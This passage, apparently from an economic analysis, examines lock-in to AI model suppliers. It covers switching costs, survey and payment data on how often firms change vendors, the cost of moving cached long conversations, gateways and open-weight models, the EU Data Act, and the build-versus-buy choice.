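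Suppose any supplier spends $100 a year to serve a customer, and changing supplier costs the customer $30. In the second year, the current supplier can charge up to $130 before the customer leaves for a rival that charges $100. Because each customer brings $30 of profit in the second year, suppliers compete for new customers until the first-year price falls to $70. The customer pays $200 over the two years, which equals the cost of providing the service. Lock-in harms the customer here only if suppliers don't compete hard for new customers, or if the customer builds so much on the service that leaving costs more than anyone expected.

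Lock-in doesn't always protect the market leader. In Farrell and Shapiro's model, a supplier with many locked-in customers often prefers to keep its price high for them and leave new customers to its rival.

AI companies have used low prices to win customers. They sold their chatbots to American government agencies for a dollar or less, and Ramp mentions free offers for OpenAI's Codex. Meta prices its Muse Spark model near or below cost, according to PitchBook, but for a different reason. Because Meta earns its money from advertising, it wants to make models cheap for everyone.

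The evidence of harvesting is much weaker. The Decoder reports that OpenAI raised prices by up to 92 percent with GPT-5.5 in spring 2026 and that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost significantly more than its predecessor. But new and existing customers faced the same prices, and the newer models may have been worth more or cost more to run. A steep price rise on an old model that firms had built systems around would be better evidence.

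A supplier could also profit from locked-in customers by letting its service get worse. In Burnat and Davidson's model, a customer that can't credibly threaten to leave has less reason to look for problems, and the supplier then does less to prevent them. In their example, lowering the switching cost from 9 to 1 on the model's scale reduces the chance of harm from 37 to 27 percent. They chose the numbers for illustration, so only the direction of the effect is meaningful, not its size.

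Besanson models a supplier that sells AI to firms it also competes with. The supplier may give these firms slower or more limited service, and its incentive to do so grows with the profit it makes on its own product. He sees an elevated risk for coding tools that use Anthropic's models and compete with its Claude Code. The risk is lower for a bank or a retailer, because its AI supplier doesn't compete with it for customers.

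### How often firms switch

Few firms replace one model supplier with another. Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in June and July 2025. They were building AI applications at start-ups and at companies with at least 5,000 employees. Over the previous year, 11 percent had changed supplier, 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23 percent had changed nothing.

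Large firms do add suppliers, however. In the survey Wang and colleagues published in January 2026, 81 percent of 100 large companies were using or testing three or more model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. A company with one model in production and two in testing would count. The sample wasn't random and included only companies that were deploying AI.

In each survey, the leading developer was one in which the publisher had invested: Anthropic for Menlo, and OpenAI for Andreessen Horowitz, which published the survey of large companies. However, Menlo measured shares of use, while Andreessen Horowitz counted companies with a model in production. The figures on switching are less obviously self-serving. Loyal customers benefit Anthropic, but Menlo has also invested in OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers many developers' models through one connection and benefits when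 customers switch between them.

Ramp's payment records are newer and don't rely on memory. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* reports that in January 2026 about 79 percent of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI. Sixteen percent of all businesses in the data paid both, twice the share of a year earlier. About 4 percent of each company's customers cancelled each month. If all customers were equally likely to cancel, 39 percent would do so within a year, far more than the 11 percent in Menlo's survey. But a firm that cancels may be giving up on AI rather than changing supplier, and a small firm can drop a monthly subscription much more easily than a software team can replace the model inside its product.

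The large overlap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's customers suggests that most of Anthropic's new customers were adding a supplier. Ramp argued that firms weren't leaving OpenAI for Anthropic, citing the two companies' equal rates of customer loss. This is weaker evidence, because firms could have been moving in both directions.

By April, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with 34.4 percent of businesses as customers against OpenAI's 32.3 percent. Of the firms that used either, 52 percent used both, so about two thirds of Anthropic's customers still paid OpenAI, and at most a third could have left OpenAI for Anthropic. But Ramp also says that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had "switched" from another AI vendor. Some may have come from a third company, or Ramp may be counting firms that moved part of their work to Anthropic and kept paying both vendors.

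### Why little switching need not mean lock-in

A firm has little reason to leave if its supplier soon catches up with the competition. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45 percent of Anthropic's users in Menlo's survey had moved to the new Sonnet model without changing supplier, and the share using Sonnet 3.5 had dropped from 83 to 16 percent. When firms do change supplier, the main reason is usually performance (61 percent) rather than price (36 percent), according to heise's *Changing of the guard*, an article on the same survey.

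The case for lock-in would be stronger if firms stayed with a supplier even when another was clearly better value. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites evidence of this kind from a study of OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Closed models, which only their developers or licensed partners can run, handled about 80 percent of the tokens. They cost at least six times as much as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models performed about 90 percent as well.

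Taboga takes the price difference partly as a sign of switching costs. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models with hardly any technical work, so switching costs should matter less there than almost anywhere else. More likely, the last 10 percent of performance was worth the money, because a failed task can cost far more than the tokens. Customers would still have had to adapt their prompts, so switching costs may explain some of the difference.

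Later figures also suggest that these customers were free to leave. The share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to closed models from the four leading American developers fell from 62 percent in January 2026 to 23 percent in July. Traffic to those models still almost tripled, because total traffic grew nearly eightfold. One start-up, Lindy, reportedly moved all its work from Claude to the Chinese model DeepSeek to save several million dollars. But OpenRouter attracts customers who like to compare models. Among ordinary businesses, Kharazian finds in *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* that demand for cheaper models has not visibly reduced adoption of OpenAI or Anthropic.

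### The cost of moving a long conversation

One switching cost looks very large as a percentage. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent the same long histories to two Chinese suppliers. The incumbent, DeepSeek, had already processed and cached each history. The new supplier, Qwen, had never seen them, which the researchers ensured by putting a unique marker in every sentence.

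| Length of history | Extra cost of the first request to the new supplier, compared with staying |
|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 1,225% |
| 100,000 tokens | 2,412% |
| 200,000 tokens | 2,529% |

With a history of 100,000 tokens, the new supplier charged about 25 times as much as the incumbent for the next answer. Most of the difference comes from the incumbent's prompt-caching discount. The new supplier's full price per token was about 20 times the incumbent's cached price, and its software split the same text into 1.38 times as many tokens. Together these would make the request about 28 times as expensive, but the actual ratio is slightly lower because the incumbent also charges full price for each new question and answer.

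The premium for switching comes from losing the incumbent's cached history, not from a surcharge by the new supplier. Lu and colleagues found that the new supplier charged 44 to 47 percent less than the incumbent charges for a history that is not in its cache. The premium therefore disappears if the incumbent has cleared its cache.

The customer also pays the premium only once per conversation, because the new supplier then caches the history too. At Qwen's prices, sending 100,000 tokens for the first time costs one or two cents. With a more expensive model, at $5 per million tokens and a 90 percent discount for cached text, the premium would be 45 cents. A firm with 10,000 such conversations in progress would pay an extra $4,500, less than 1 percent of the invented retailer's migration cost. Slow answers could deter customers more than the extra cost. With the longest history, the new supplier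 took 71 seconds to begin its first answer, and 41 seconds even after it had cached the history.

One proposal is for suppliers to discount conversation history that a customer brings from another supplier, with a bigger discount for older text. For a history of ten rounds, this would cut the first charge by between 4 and 68 percent, depending on how fast the price falls with age. No supplier offers this discount, and a new supplier would need a way to verify the text's age. Given the sums involved, the discount would matter mainly to firms that constantly move very long conversations between suppliers.

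### What makes it easier to leave

A gateway is software between a firm's applications and the AI models they use, which lets programmers change the model in one place. JPMorgan built such a portal for more than 200,000 employees, and its chief data and analytics officer said the plan was "not to be beholden to any one model provider". Harvey, which sells AI to lawyers, began with only OpenAI's models. In 2025 it found that seven models, three of them from developers other than OpenAI, beat its original system on its own legal test. It now sends different tasks to different companies' models.

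Gateways remove the work of reconnecting software, but a new model may still respond differently to existing prompts. Besanson expects dependence to persist where a firm has built a product around one model's particular features or fine-tuning. A firm that wants to be able to switch vendors therefore needs its own test cases with known good answers, which it can run on any model.

Shared protocols help in a similar way. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting models to databases and other tools, so a firm can write a connector once and use it with any model that supports the standard. Taboga still counts setting up the protocol as a switching cost, because the firm has to arrange passwords and access rules. At a bank, deciding what an agent may access could easily take longer than writing the connector.

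Open-weight models limit a supplier's power most directly, because a firm can run the same model on its own computers or pay another company to run it. Most firms don't have the hardware and specialists to run one themselves. In Menlo's survey, open models handled 13 percent of the work, down from 19 percent six months earlier, partly because they performed worse and partly because firms were reluctant to use Chinese companies' services. Open models have improved a lot since then. Even a firm that never uses one may benefit if its supplier has to keep prices down to compete with them.

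Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has given customers of cloud services the right to leave a supplier with no more than two months' notice. The old supplier normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From January 12, 2027, suppliers may not charge for the switch, although a customer may still owe a penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early. The Act defines cloud services broadly, so it probably covers most AI that firms use online. The right to export data should help with stored conversations. But the retailer would still have to adapt its prompts and retrain its staff, so the Act would probably remove little of the retailer's $500,000.

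### Building instead of buying

Firms can also avoid a software vendor by using coding agents to write the software themselves. In the McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 32 percent of respondents at organisations that use AI said theirs had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. The share was highest in technology (41 percent) and healthcare (39 percent), and lowest in insurance (19 percent) and the public and social sector (17 percent). Only 47 respondents worked in healthcare and 40 in insurance, so those two figures are rough.

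The question covers anything from a small reporting tool to a whole accounting system, and respondents can answer yes on the basis of a single case. The answers therefore show that building software is a realistic alternative for many firms, but they don't measure the amount of business that software vendors are losing.

Writing software is also the smaller part of its cost. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (Klotz, 2026) cites the common estimate that 60 to 80 percent of the lifetime cost comes after the first version, in running, fixing and extending it. Suppose a program costs $100,000 to write and $300,000 to run and maintain. If coding agents cut the writing cost by 80 percent and the later costs by 10 percent, the total falls from $400,000 to $290,000. The saving is useful, but much smaller than a manager might expect after watching an agent write the program in a day.

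Klotz expects firms to build simple tools and any software that sets them apart from competitors, and to keep buying systems that regulators inspect or that the business can't run without. A vendor can spread the cost of certification over many customers, and a firm that builds its own bears the liability when it fails. Hospitals may be building scheduling tools rather than replacing patient record systems, which would reconcile the high figure for healthcare with his prediction.

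Firms that build their own software still depend on the supplier of their coding agent. Klotz thinks this dependence is weaker than dependence on a software vendor, because the firm owns its code and can use another company's agent to change it. But the supplier may see the firm's source code and much of how its business works, unless the firm runs the model itself.

Both Andreessen Horowitz surveys found that large firms were moving from building their own AI applications on top of a model to buying finished ones, because in-house tools were hard to maintain and seldom gave the firm an advantage. This is compatible with McKinsey's result, since a company can buy its customer service agent and still build its own replacement for a small program that used to cost it $20,000 a year.

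### Whether lock-in slows adoption

The published results of the American and euro-area surveys of obstacles to AI don't list dependence on a supplier as an answer, so they can't show how many firms it deters. It probably deters few small firms, because one that pays $20 a month for a chatbot and can cancel next month has almost no reason to worry about depending on its supplier.

Large firms that worry about lock-in seem to respond mainly by buying from several suppliers. The worry only partly explains this, since Wang and colleagues found that firms use several suppliers mostly because different models are good at different things. These surveys cover only firms that already use AI, so they would miss any that stayed away.

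Lock-in could plausibly slow the deepest uses of AI. A firm might put off using an agent to run its whole claims process if doing so would force it to accept whatever price the supplier asked. It might also spend months building a gateway that lets it switch suppliers before it deploys anything. But suppliers that expect to keep their customers have more reason to offer cheap trials and discounts, which encourage firms to start.

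Lock-in has a clearer effect on who profits. The invented retailer uses as much AI as it would without switching costs, but up to $250,000 a year goes to its supplier. Investors seem to believe that companies that only make models do not have the strongest hold on customers. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, in July 2026, shares in two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35 and 17 percent in the days around the release. Microsoft and Alibaba, which also sell cloud services and much else, lost less than 1 percent. Taboga warns that other news moved share prices on the same days, but the wide gap fits his argument that customers are harder to win away from a whole service than from a model.

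Even so, lock-in can explain very little of why most firms see no profit from AI. The median firm in the CFO Survey expected to spend $35,000 on AI in 2026. If its supplier overcharged it by 12.5 percent of the original bill, the same proportion as the retailer's, the firm would lose about $4,400 a year.
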